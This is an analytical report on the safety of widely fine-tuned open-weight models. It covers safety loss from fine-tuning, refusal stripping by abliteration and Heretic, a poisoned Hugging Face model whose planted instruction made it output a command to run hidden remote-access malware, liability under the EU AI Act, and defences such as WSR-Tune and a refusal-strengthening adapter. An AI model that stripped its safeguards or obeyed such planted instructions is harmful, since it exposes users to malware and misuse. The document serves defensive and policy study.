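Deliberately hidden flaws, such as the trigger words that Qi and colleagues planted, are harder to find. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences. If a million people each tried a million different sequences, they would cover at most 0.1% of them.

Access to the weights still helps, because it allows tests that can't be run through a chat window. Methods for detecting hidden triggers can benefit from comparing a model with its base model, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees* describes one that works less well without the base model's weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers could detect a trait in a fine-tuned model's internal activity on prompts where its behaviour showed no sign of it.

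Outsiders have also used public weights to expose a false claim. In September 2024, the makers of Reflection-70B promoted the model as a breakthrough in fine-tuning. People compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims did not hold up, according to *modelDNA* (2026). This is probably the closest equivalent to spotting a bad line of code, although the comparison revealed something about the model's origin rather than a danger in its behaviour.

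The strongest case for wider access to fine-tuning is that it helps safety research. Outside researchers discovered accidental safety loss and emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models themselves, and they could not have found either problem by chatting with the original models.

Researchers also use fine-tuning to test defences. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper describes work with EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford on removing hazardous biology from pretraining data. The resulting models were about ten times more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than models protected by earlier methods, which usually failed after a few dozen to a couple of hundred training steps. The researchers had to attack the models by fine-tuning them to measure that resistance.

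These discoveries are good evidence for giving independent researchers access, but small teams of specialists made them, so they don't show that discoveries increase with the number of hobbyists. Some of the work used OpenAI's hosted service, so researchers did not always need downloadable weights. Because that service is closing, future studies of this kind will rely more on open-weight models or special agreements with companies.

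### Getting a fix to every copy

Finding a flaw makes people safer only if someone repairs the models they use. With ordinary software, a maintainer publishes a correction and many computers install it automatically. Correcting a base model produces new weights, but doesn't change the derivatives people have already made from the old ones. The clinic would have to fine-tune the new version, test it and replace its old model. Its existing LoRA adapter might not work with the new version, because training fitted the adapter to the old weights.

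If the clinic kept its training examples, it could repeat the fine-tuning on a small model for less than a dollar. The harder part is learning about the flaw, realising that it applies to the clinic's own model and having someone available to do the work.

Poor records make this less likely. Hugging Face lets people name the base model behind a derivative, but it doesn't require them to or check what they write. *modelDNA* cites research that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the models on the site. Some of those were trained from scratch and have no parent, but a warning about a flaw in one base model would still not reach the users of many of its descendants, especially those several steps removed. A clinic, for example, might have fine-tuned a compressed copy of a merged model without knowing which company trained the original.

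Suppose that ten clinics share a flaw and that a developer publishes a corrected base model. If they all use the same hosted model, the host can protect all ten with one change. If they run their own derivatives and each has an 80% chance of making the repair within a month, eight will do so on average, but the chance that all ten do is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

Han and Takahashi write that each organisation must then decide whether to keep using the model, block it or patch it, often without knowing fully how its supplier trained it. Waiting is risky because attackers also learn of a flaw when it is announced, and an attack on the old base model may well work on derivatives that nobody has updated.

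Wider participation increases the number of people who could write a repair. A volunteer can publish a corrected derivative of an open model even if its developer has lost interest, which is impossible with a closed model. But distributing the repair is the weak point, and it gets harder as the number of independent copies grows.

### When a provider withdraws

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that people who run a model on their own hardware keep access to the same version and do not depend on an outside provider, whereas a company can change a hosted model without notice. If all ten clinics had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI, they would all lose their model at once when OpenAI retired it, but clinics that had saved an open-weight model could keep using it.

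The benefit is greatest for small models that run on an ordinary PC. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running Llama 3.1 405B would take at least eight high-end GPUs, which would cost about $200,000, not including the servers. A clinic that saved the weights of such a model would still need to rent machines, though it could switch hosts.

Keeping the same version also means keeping its flaws. A clinic that never updates its model avoids unwelcome changes by the developer but misses improvements to refusals or medical accuracy. Models stripped of their safeguards also stay in circulation, because the developer cannot change those copies either.

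### Safety in neglected languages

Large developers do most of their safety training and testing in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined how language models internally processed harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For most combinations of model and language, the models retained less than 10% of the internal refusal signal seen in English. The models seemed to represent the meaning of the prompts without connecting it to refusal.

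Local researchers can use fine-tuning to address this. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) worked on Hausa, which more than 200 million people speak. The team, mostly from African institutions, machine-translated 10,000 examples of safe answers into Hausa and corrected 3,000 by hand. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using LoRA and two GPUs, then tested it on 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They also tried adding preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

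| | Base model | Fine-tuned on 3,000 corrected examples | Fine-tuned on all 10,000 | All 10,000 plus preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 9.6% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 11.0% |
| Language quality of refusals (0 to 1) | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| Helpfulness on harmless prompts (0 to 1) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

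The base model's perfect refusal rate was misleading. Its Hausa was so poor that it could hardly write anything useful, harmful or not, and an AI judge rated 96% of its refusals as low quality. Fine-tuning on all the examples made the refusals much more fluent, but the model then refused a quarter of the harmless prompts. Preference training reversed most of the increase in refusals of harmless prompts, but also nearly all the gain in fluency.

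This benefit is real but limited. Because every version refused every harmful prompt, the test could not show whether fine-tuning had made the model safer. The scores also came from Google's Gemini rather than from Hausa speakers. The warning about the base model may be the experiment's most useful finding. If poor Hausa was preventing harmful answers, a community that improved the model's Hausa for everyday use could make it more dangerous unless it also added safety training. *BYOL* (2026), a project that adapts models to smaller languages, raises a similar concern. Its method of merging models helps preserve safety behaviour learned in English, but its developers think this is unlikely to be enough in the new language and suggest building separate safety filters for individual languages.

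### A filter for Southeast Asia

One example of such a filter comes from Southeast Asia. The region has more than 671 million people, yet *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that nobody had written a safety benchmark in the region's own languages, and set out to create one. In *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the region and from Google then fine-tuned open-weight models to recognise harmful prompts and answers in eight languages. Existing filters missed some local problems, and one, for example, did not block a prompt that assumed all Indonesians are Muslim.

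The team used other AI models to write and label about 870,000 training examples per language, on subjects such as food, festivals and politics. Thirty-two native speakers then each checked 100 examples. They rated 80% as high quality and found that 8%, mostly in Burmese, had poor writing and wrong labels.

On the regional benchmark, the largest version scored 79.5 out of 100 at identifying harmful prompts, slightly above the 75.1 scored by ShieldGemma, a leading general filter. The gap was much larger for harmful answers, where the scores were 75.2 and 55.2. Tasawong also led the work on the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable.

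It would also help to know how much of the gain required fine-tuning. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes research in which translating text into English before classifying it worked better than multilingual filters for most languages tested. For some communities, a good translator and an English filter might be enough. Translation is less likely to help when the harm depends on local customs that the English filter does not cover.

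Fine-tuning has allowed people outside the largest AI companies to work on problems those companies had neglected. But the people in both projects were trained researchers, and the Southeast Asian team had substantial resources. A filter also protects only the people whose providers install it. The number of newcomers who fine-tune a model for their own language is a poor measure of this benefit unless some of them also test for safety.

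### Limits on concentrated power

Some supporters value wide access more for limiting the power of a few companies than for its technical benefits. Casper says that open-weight models "diffuse power and influence" and that this benefit, along with the safety research they allow, is hard to overstate. A company with the only capable model could decide which languages it handled well, which political subjects it avoided and who could use it. People who can fine-tune a model can change those decisions without asking permission. People who never fine-tune one may also benefit, because a company has less freedom to raise prices or impose unpopular rules when its customers can leave.

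People who want to do harm gain the same freedom. One can also accept the goal but doubt that fine-tuning achieves it, because modifiers still depend on the few organisations that can afford to pretrain a competitive base model. For example, two of SEA-Guard's three versions started from regional adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen and the third from Google's Gemma, and models from Meta, Google and OpenAI helped to write the training data. The team could choose its own definition of harmful content, but not what its base models had learned in pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues' results suggest that pretraining has a lasting influence.

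This dependence gives a company more power over its future models than over those it has already released. It has little control over people who already have a model's weights. It can't raise the price or remove a language from their copies. But it can decide what goes into its next model and whether to release those weights too. If the leading developers stopped releasing weights, modifiers could keep improving the models they had, but those models would gradually fall behind newer ones.

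People who modify AI models moved from Mistral's models to Meta's and then to Alibaba's Qwen in little more than two years, so no company's lead was secure. But all three companies could afford to pretrain large models, so modifiers could still choose only from what such companies were willing to release. One more independent developer of competitive base models would probably widen that choice more than a thousand more people fine-tuning Qwen would.

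## Who is responsible for an adapted model

An adapted model often reaches its users through a chain of people and companies. A base developer trains the original, a modifier changes it, a redistributor compresses and reposts it, a host such as Hugging Face stores the files, and a user runs it. Each controls one step and knows little about the others, so when the model does harm, it can be hard to say who should have prevented it. The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the developers of large base models and on companies that build AI into products, and few on most of those in between.

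A case from November 2026 shows how many parties can be involved in one adapted model. An account called Mir2k offered a free model on Hugging Face called Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF. The name suggests that Alibaba trained the base model, that the account huihui-ai removed its refusals, and that Mir2k reposted it in compressed form. Mir2k had also hidden in the file a program that gives an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. On 26 November, Mir2k added an instruction that made the model start every reply with a command to unpack and run that program. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) summarises the investigation by malspark, which scanned all 3.27 million public models on the site. People had downloaded Mir2k's model 1,488 times, and it was still online the next day.

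Mir2k is plainly to blame, but is known only by that username. Alibaba had no control over the reposted file, and nothing suggests that huihui-ai knew about it. Hugging Face could have found the hidden program, since malspark did.

Responsibility for accidents is harder to assign. Suppose the clinic's model gives a patient the wrong dose. The fault could come from the base model, from a medical version somebody built on it, from rounding when a redistributor compressed that version, or from the clinic's fine-tuning on its own letters. The clinic may have no record of the medical adaptation or the compression.

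### How records fade along the chain

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces chains of adapted models among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It uses the tags in which people name the parent model and say whether they fine-tuned, quantized (compressed) or merged it. The family tree for Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, contains 147 models in five generations. IBM's original has 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized, and all later generations come from two of the fine-tuned ones. Some other chains on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

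Because these tags are voluntary, careless modifiers and those with something to hide are probably the most likely to be missing from the trees.

A derivative model often has a different licence from its parent. A licence sets the terms on which other people may use a model, and some developers use it to prohibit harmful uses. Among 320,065 links between a parent and its derivative, the licence changed in 15%. To test whether these changes tended to go in a consistent direction, researchers ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible went from a higher-ranked licence to a lower-ranked one. Even with the best ranking, only about half of random changes would have gone that way, but 84% of the real ones did.

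Most of the early positions belong to restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma models and several of Meta's Llama models, and most of the later ones to licences with fewer limits on use. One exception is the Llama 3.3 licence, which comes after the very permissive MIT licence. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits uses such as sexual chatbots. When people who modify a model replace this licence, they most often choose the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, neither of which has such terms.

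A 15% chance of change at each step adds up. If the steps were independent and nobody restored an old licence, the original would survive five steps in

0.85⁵ ≈ 44%

of cases.

Laufer and colleagues suspect that modifiers change licences because their preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Habit could also explain many of the changes, because a modifier may pick a familiar licence from a menu without reading the old one. The study did not establish how many changes broke the original terms. But a modifier generally can't grant rights that the developer withheld, so the new licence may mislead everyone who later uses or adapts the model.

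Keeping the original licence might not prevent much harm either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points to allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) cites the harsher view that such restrictions can be "governance theater", which protects the publisher from liability but does little about the harm.

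Derivative models also tend to have less documentation than their parents. The main record of a model is its model card, a page that can describe its training, purpose and risks. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, or roughly 5,000 characters shorter. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Such phrases appeared in the cards of fine-tuned models and LoRA adapters but not in those of merged or quantized models, which suggests that popular training programs insert them.

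A short model card can be reasonable if it links to a full one that already describes the base model. But only the modifier knows which examples were used for fine-tuning and what tests followed. Choksi and colleagues cite a survey of Hugging Face in which 14% of models named their training data and 18% mentioned possible biases.

### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties

The AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many tasks. The provider is normally whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. Providers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, they must also test it for dangers and reduce them, report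 serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) issued guidelines under which a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

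A standard estimate puts the arithmetic operations needed for training at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and a modifier fine-tunes all the parameters on 10 million tokens.

- Original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations
- Threshold, one third of that: 2.4 × 10²³
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 10 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

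The modifier falls short of the threshold by a factor of 500,000. The original and modified models have the same number of parameters, so the comparison depends only on tokens, and the modifier would need to train on more than a third of the original number, or 5 trillion. At the $0.44 per million tokens that Thinking Machines charges for training one model of this size, that would cost about $2.2 million.

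| Change to the 8-billion-parameter model | Training tokens | Operations | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals with Heretic | None | No training run | Not applicable |
| The clinic's letters | 1.2 million | 5.8 × 10¹⁶ | About 4 million times |
| The example above | 10 million | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 500,000 times |
| Enough to reach the threshold | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10²³ | At the threshold |

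Developers often keep their training figures private. A modifier who doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing was used to train the original model applies a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. The modifier in the example would still have used only about 1/70,000 of the lower threshold.

Even modifiers who cross the threshold have lighter duties than the original developer. They need to document only their changes and the data they added. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the additional safety duties and must notify the Commission.

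Hosted fine-tuning makes it harder to tell who counts as the modifier. The Commission says an important factor may be who controls the weights. A clinic that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's servers never held the weights, so OpenAI might count as the modifier. If the clinic had fine-tuned a downloaded model, the clinic would clearly be the modifier.

A modifier that falls below the threshold still has some legal duties. A company that builds a model into a product may be the provider of an AI system, and the Act has separate rules for such providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines cover only the AI Act, so other laws, such as those on privacy, still apply to the clinic.

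The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they show how the Commission intends to enforce it, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. The EU has also amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that applies from 27 July 2026 and is meant to simplify the rules and reduce overlaps with other laws, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The guidelines are based on the Act as it stood a year earlier, so anyone close to the threshold would need to check them against the amended text.

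### Whether computing tracks risk

The Commission's reasoning is sound for very large modifications. Someone who uses a third as much computing as the original training required has probably used a lot of new data, and the result is likely to differ from the base model in ways that regulators and users should know about. A relative threshold also avoids penalising people who modify small models, because the threshold and the computing needed for each change are both lower for those models.

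The threshold works much less well as a measure of danger. Ten harmful examples undid many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, and Heretic needs no training. The threshold also does not account for what the data contains. Training on ten million tokens of doctors' letters takes the same number of operations as training on ten million tokens of practice at breaking into computers. The threshold will rarely burden people who make harmless changes, but it will miss nearly everyone who deliberately makes a model more dangerous.

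The broader wording about a significant change in "systemic risk" could in principle cover someone who strips the safeguards from one of the most powerful models. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge read the guidelines as calling for a case-by-case assessment, with the one-third figure as a presumption. The Commission's FAQ is narrower and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass one third. A hobbyist who relied on the FAQ would reasonably conclude that running Heretic on any model created no duties under these rules.

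The Commission spared small modifiers so that they could build on existing models without an excessive burden. It also compared fine-tuning with repairs to ordinary products, where only important changes legally create a new product. It acknowledged that few modifications would meet the test at first, but it expects more to do so as people use more computing power to modify models, and it says its approach may change.

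There is a case for some leniency about documentation. Roughly 505,000 language models were active on Hugging Face at the end of 2025. Documenting them all properly would take about 5 million hours at ten hours per model, and much of that time would go to models that hardly anyone downloads.

### Hugging Face as a gatekeeper

Hosts can see what people post more easily than regulators can, but the guidelines do not treat hosts as providers. Someone who develops a model and uploads it to another party's repository is the provider. Hugging Face's own rules therefore matter a great deal.

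Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name ended in "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber". The account that posted it, Audnai, still had another GLM-5.3 model with its refusals removed, which users could download after accepting conditions. Audnai said that this model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in its own tests. Audnai also offered an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1, and other accounts advertised models for offensive hacking. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

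Hugging Face's policy depends on what a model is designed for, and the clearest evidence of that is usually what its maker writes. The maker of a general-purpose model without refusals can truthfully say it was not designed for crime, even if it would help a criminal as much as the model Hugging Face removed. A maker can also avoid attention by choosing a blander name. Civitai had a similar problem before it banned all depictions of real people. Hugging Face could adopt an equally simple rule and ban all models without refusals, but it would lose the ones that security testers and novelists use for lawful work.

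Researchers disagree about what should be acceptable. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering models without safeguards to everyone is a different matter. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how abliteration works, felt "a bit torn".

Models are also harder to moderate than most online content. A scanner can find malware like Mir2k's in a model's file, but it can't detect a dangerous ability there. Choksi and colleagues note that the harm a model can do may become apparent only after people start using it. Their example is GPT-4chan, which its maker fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously hateful forum and then used to post thousands more there.

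A host also cannot rely on users to report most problems. Choksi and colleagues collected 1,122,334 models from Hugging Face and found that only 8.5% had any discussion comments or proposed changes. Most models never gain a community that might notice a fault, and there may be nobody left to maintain a model once its users have moved to a newer one.

Hugging Face, which makes these decisions, may soon have a new owner. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) announced in September that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. The sale has not gone through, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that regulators still had to clear it. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and harm its rivals, according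 to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

Huang promised that the site would support models "from every model builder" and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it. Those promises are about competition and don't cover which derivatives the site should remove. Nvidia could easily afford more moderators, but it also sells the chips people use to train and run open-weight models, so it has a reason to prefer a large, busy site to a strict one.

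### Where the duties could go

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel would place the main duty on base developers. They propose a tiered system with stricter conditions for releasing the weights of more capable models. Developers would have to show that a release was safe, and might offer the weights of some future models only to verified users for approved purposes. At present, each developer sets its own conditions. They contrast OpenAI, which tested how dangerous malicious fine-tuning could make gpt-oss, with DeepSeek and Alibaba, which released similar models within weeks and presented no comparable tests.

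Leading base developers are few, have the money for testing, can act before anyone has a copy of the model, and can foresee the cheapest attacks. The Commission gives those who modify systemic-risk models beyond the one-third threshold their own safety duties, partly because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of so large a change. By the same logic, the original developer should bear some responsibility for changes it can foresee, such as somebody stripping the refusals from its model within days. The Commission does not exempt a powerful model from the systemic-risk rules just because its developer has added safeguards, which makes sense for open-weight models because other people can remove those safeguards.

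This approach would spare small modifiers the paperwork, but it could limit their access to models. A team like the one that adapted a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to Hausa would probably be little affected, because small models would fall into a lenient tier. Verification for the strongest models would be a greater obstacle, especially for volunteers and researchers without a well-known institution behind them. Nearly every leading developer would also have to cooperate. If one of them released an equally capable model without conditions, people could modify that instead.

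Duties on hosts would work at a later point in the chain. Stokel-Walker's report contains no detailed plan, only Woodward's suggestion that there should be conversations with companies like Hugging Face. A modest duty might require a host to apply its own rules consistently, explain its removals and ask uploaders to name the base model. A stronger one would require it to review models before they appear. Hugging Face gained about 530,000 public models in seven months of 2026, or roughly 2,500 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take

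2,500 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 420 hours a day,

or the work of more than 50 full-time reviewers. Nvidia could pay for that, but a small non-profit host could not, so the rule might leave Hugging Face with even fewer competitors. Small modifiers would face delays and mistaken removals, and a lone security researcher has less chance of getting a decision reversed than a large company does. Removal also leaves existing copies in circulation.

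The best argument for placing some duty on modifiers is that they know more than anyone else about what they changed and why. Full provider duties would drive away many hobbyists and small organisations. A lighter duty could resemble the Commission's existing rule for most modifiers above its threshold, who must document only the change. The clinic would record the base model, the source of its letters and any safety tests it had run. Its staff could do that in an hour or two, and anyone later investigating a wrong dose could use the records to trace it.

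Laufer and colleagues' findings suggest how a legal duty to document adapted models could fail. Training programs would soon fill in the required form automatically, which might produce thousands of complete but uninformative model cards. People who post harmful models under false names would ignore the form or lie on it. Documentation duties are therefore more useful for tracing accidents than for preventing misuse.

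Regulators could limit the cost by basing duties on how often a model is downloaded instead of how much computing went into it. Because so few models receive nearly all of Hugging Face's downloads, a rule that applied only to the top 1.5%, or roughly 44,000 models, would exempt almost every newcomer. The rule could take effect once a model passed a certain number of downloads, if the host first filtered out automated traffic. It would do little about an attacker who needs only one obscure model, or about derivatives that nobody publishes. The clinic's model would be one of these unpublished derivatives, and only the clinic, of all the parties in the chain, would know that the model was advising patients.

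## What can make widely available fine-tuning safer

The clinic's staff know what their model is for, but they probably don't know how to stop fine-tuning from weakening its refusals. The people who do know mostly write training software, run fine-tuning services or train base models. They can take measures that prevent accidents, and some of these also make deliberate misuse harder. A measure that the person fine-tuning the model can switch off helps only against accidents, because someone who wants a harmful model will switch it off.

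### Safer defaults in training tools

Beginners tend to keep a tool's default settings, so tool makers can prevent accidents by choosing safer defaults, even when users don't know that fine-tuning can damage safety. The learning rate is the easiest setting to change. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) describes experiments with harmless examples that damage safety unusually badly. At learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵, the models became more harmful until the effect levelled off, so a lower rate may be a simple protection.

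Tool makers can't apply that limit to every job, because LoRA needs much higher learning rates than full fine-tuning. If full fine-tuning works well at 10⁻⁵, a LoRA rate 20 to 100 times higher would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, which is above the limit. A rate that is too low also leaves the model bad at its task. A sensible default would depend on the method and the model, and the tool could start low and raise the rate only if the model failed to learn.

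A second default concerns the prompt template, the standard text that a program puts around each request before passing it to the model. The template may include a safety prompt, such as an instruction to be helpful but refuse harmful requests. Lyu and colleagues found in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) that fine-tuned models became much less safe on requests formatted like their training examples, but stayed safe when the format differed in certain ways. They propose leaving the safety prompt out during training and adding it when people use the model. The clinic would train on notes and letters without the safety prompt, then put the prompt in front of every new note.

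A beginner is unlikely to think of fine-tuning a model without a safety prompt and adding the prompt only when the model is used, because it usually makes sense to train and use a model in the same format. The method may work because hundreds of training examples in which a safety prompt precedes an ordinary answer would teach the model to ignore that prompt. It costs nothing, but whoever runs the model can delete the prompt, so it guards only against accidents.

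Tools can also mix examples of correct refusals into the training data. The program then minimises L + αS, where L is the loss on the task, S is the loss on the refusals, and α reflects how many refusals the tool adds. For a small step with learning rate η, the refusal loss changes by about

ΔS ≈ −η (∇L · ∇S + α‖∇S‖²).

The first term is the conflict described earlier between the task and the refusals. The second term always pushes S down. If the model already gives the refusals in the data, ∇S is close to zero, so the second term is weak at first. It grows as training starts to damage those refusals.

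*Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reviewed research in which a small number of safety examples made models much safer without making them less useful. It also cited evidence that defences fail when the learning rate is high or training passes through the data many times. A tool that adds safety examples therefore has to control these settings too.

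### Training around the refusals

A more elaborate approach is to find the parts of a model that its refusals depend on, freeze them, and train the rest. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* that freezing individual parameters works poorly because refusals depend on combinations of parameters. Their method, WSR-Tune, freezes those combinations.

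Freezing some of a model's weights may not preserve its refusals, because training can still change other weights that those refusals depend on. Suppose one row of a matrix holds the weights 3 and 1, and harmful requests reach it as the input (1, 1). The output is 3 + 1 = 4, and the model needs this 4 to refuse. If a tool freezes the first weight and training changes the second to −1, the output falls to 3 − 1 = 2 and the model stops refusing.

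WSR-Tune would describe the same row by its sum, 4, and its difference, 2. If it freezes the sum and training raises the difference to 6, the weights change from 3 and 1 to 5 and −1. Harmful requests still produce 5 − 1 = 4, so the model keeps its refusal. The output for another input, (1, 0), changes from 3 to 5, so the model can still learn.

In a real model, the method has five steps:

1. Run harmful prompts and correct refusals through the model, and record the inputs that reach each chosen matrix W.
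2. Put these inputs into a matrix H and calculate HHᵀ = UΣUᵀ. The columns of U are the directions in which the inputs are strongest, in order.
3. Rewrite the matrix in those directions as W̃ = WU. The model behaves exactly as before, because W = W̃Uᵀ.
4. Measure how strongly each number in W̃ affects the loss on the refusals, and freeze the top 10%.
5. Fine-tune the other 90% on the task.

The team trained models on mathematics using WSR-Tune, ordinary fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with safety examples mixed in, then compared the results. They sent the models harmful requests, both directly and disguised by three automatic methods. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of these attacks that succeeded (lower is better) and the second is accuracy on mathematics problems.

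| Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safety examples mixed in | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% / 41.2% | 13.6% / 38.4% | 6.9% / 39.0% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0% / 45.9% | 5.8% / 46.6% | 1.4% / 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7% / 21.5% | 8.2% / 22.3% | 6.4% / 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3% / 12.1% | 6.2% / 14.0% | 5.6% / 13.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6% / 67.3% | 6.7% / 67.7% | 2.7% / 70.8% |
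| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4% / 69.8% | 8.5% / 70.9% | 5.0% / 70.8% |

Mixing in safety examples helped all four Llama models but made Qwen and Gemma about 3 points worse, possibly because the added refusals replaced a way of refusing that already worked well. If so, a tool could use the model's own refusals as safety examples, since Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers does little damage. Until somebody tests this, tool makers should not add safety examples for every model.

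WSR-Tune did better than ordinary fine-tuning on safety in all six cases and on mathematics in five. The safety gains were large for the old Llama-2 models and less than one point for Qwen and Gemma, which were still fairly safe after ordinary fine-tuning.

The change of directions in step 3 may matter less than the method's name suggests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the most safety-relevant parameters without that step reduced the attack success rate to 9.2%, with 40.4% accuracy. Adding the step lowered attack success by another 2.3 percentage points and accuracy by 1.4 points. The step made a much bigger difference on a separately safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B, where attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.0% after freezing a tenth of the original parameters and 14.7% with WSR-Tune.

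The main score counts an attack as successful if the answer doesn't open with a stock refusal phrase, so it misses cases where the model refuses and then complies. WSR-Tune still kept its advantage when an AI judge scored the full answers. WSR-Tune adds a single calculation before training and has a version for LoRA, so a popular training library could build it in. Beginners are unlikely to use it until one does.

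### A patch for finished models

None of these methods helps someone who downloads a derivative that another person has already trained. The Safety Direction Adapter is a small file that strengthens refusals in a finished model without further training. Han and Takahashi tested it on the public derivatives described earlier.

To make the file, they run about 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts through the developer's own safety-trained model. In each layer, they record the internal activity just before the model starts to answer, average it separately for the two kinds of prompt, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is a direction v that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The patch then strengthens whatever certain matrices write along that direction:

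W′ = W + λv(vᵀW).

For the smaller models, λ is 0.2. Because v has a length of 1, the part of the output that lies along v grows by a fifth,

vᵀW′x = vᵀWx + 0.2 × vᵀWx = 1.2 × vᵀWx,

while anything at right angles to v stays the same. The result is exact for the original model and approximate for a derivative, whose matrices have changed. The correction has a rank of 1, so it fits in the smallest possible LoRA adapter. One file serves every derivative of the same base model, and users can remove it if it causes trouble. Calculating the directions takes one or two minutes on a single older data-centre GPU.

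The table gives average scores out of 100 before and after the patch. Higher is better in every column.

| Derivatives | Safety | Refusal of hacking requests | Acceptance of harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Four of Qwen3-1.7B | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| Four of Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
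| Four of Qwen3.5-27B | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

Safety improved in every group, but the models also refused more harmless requests, and this increase was greatest in the largest models. Three of the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives scored 1 to 2 points lower overall with the patch than without it.

Some of the side effects come from the choice of harmless prompts. When Han and Takahashi replaced the harmless prompts from their benchmarks with everyday instructions, the patch's overall effect on one of those three models rose from −1.8 to +0.5 points. For a Qwen derivative that somebody had trained on harmful data, the same change raised the overall gain from 0.2 to 2.8 points but cut the safety gain from 4.6 to 1.6.

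The safety gains are uncertain. The patch was built and tested with prompts from the same benchmarks, so it may work less well on other kinds of requests. Scoring the same answers with one AI judge instead of three sometimes turned a safety gain into a loss. In a few cases, the judges changed their verdict even though the start of the model's answer had barely changed.

The patch protects only against accidents, because anyone can detach it. Han and Takahashi also warn that people could reuse the directions to weaken refusals, and they plan to release the files in stages. Redistributors could reach users who never handle an adapter themselves by offering patched copies alongside the ordinary ones.

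### Checks by hosted services

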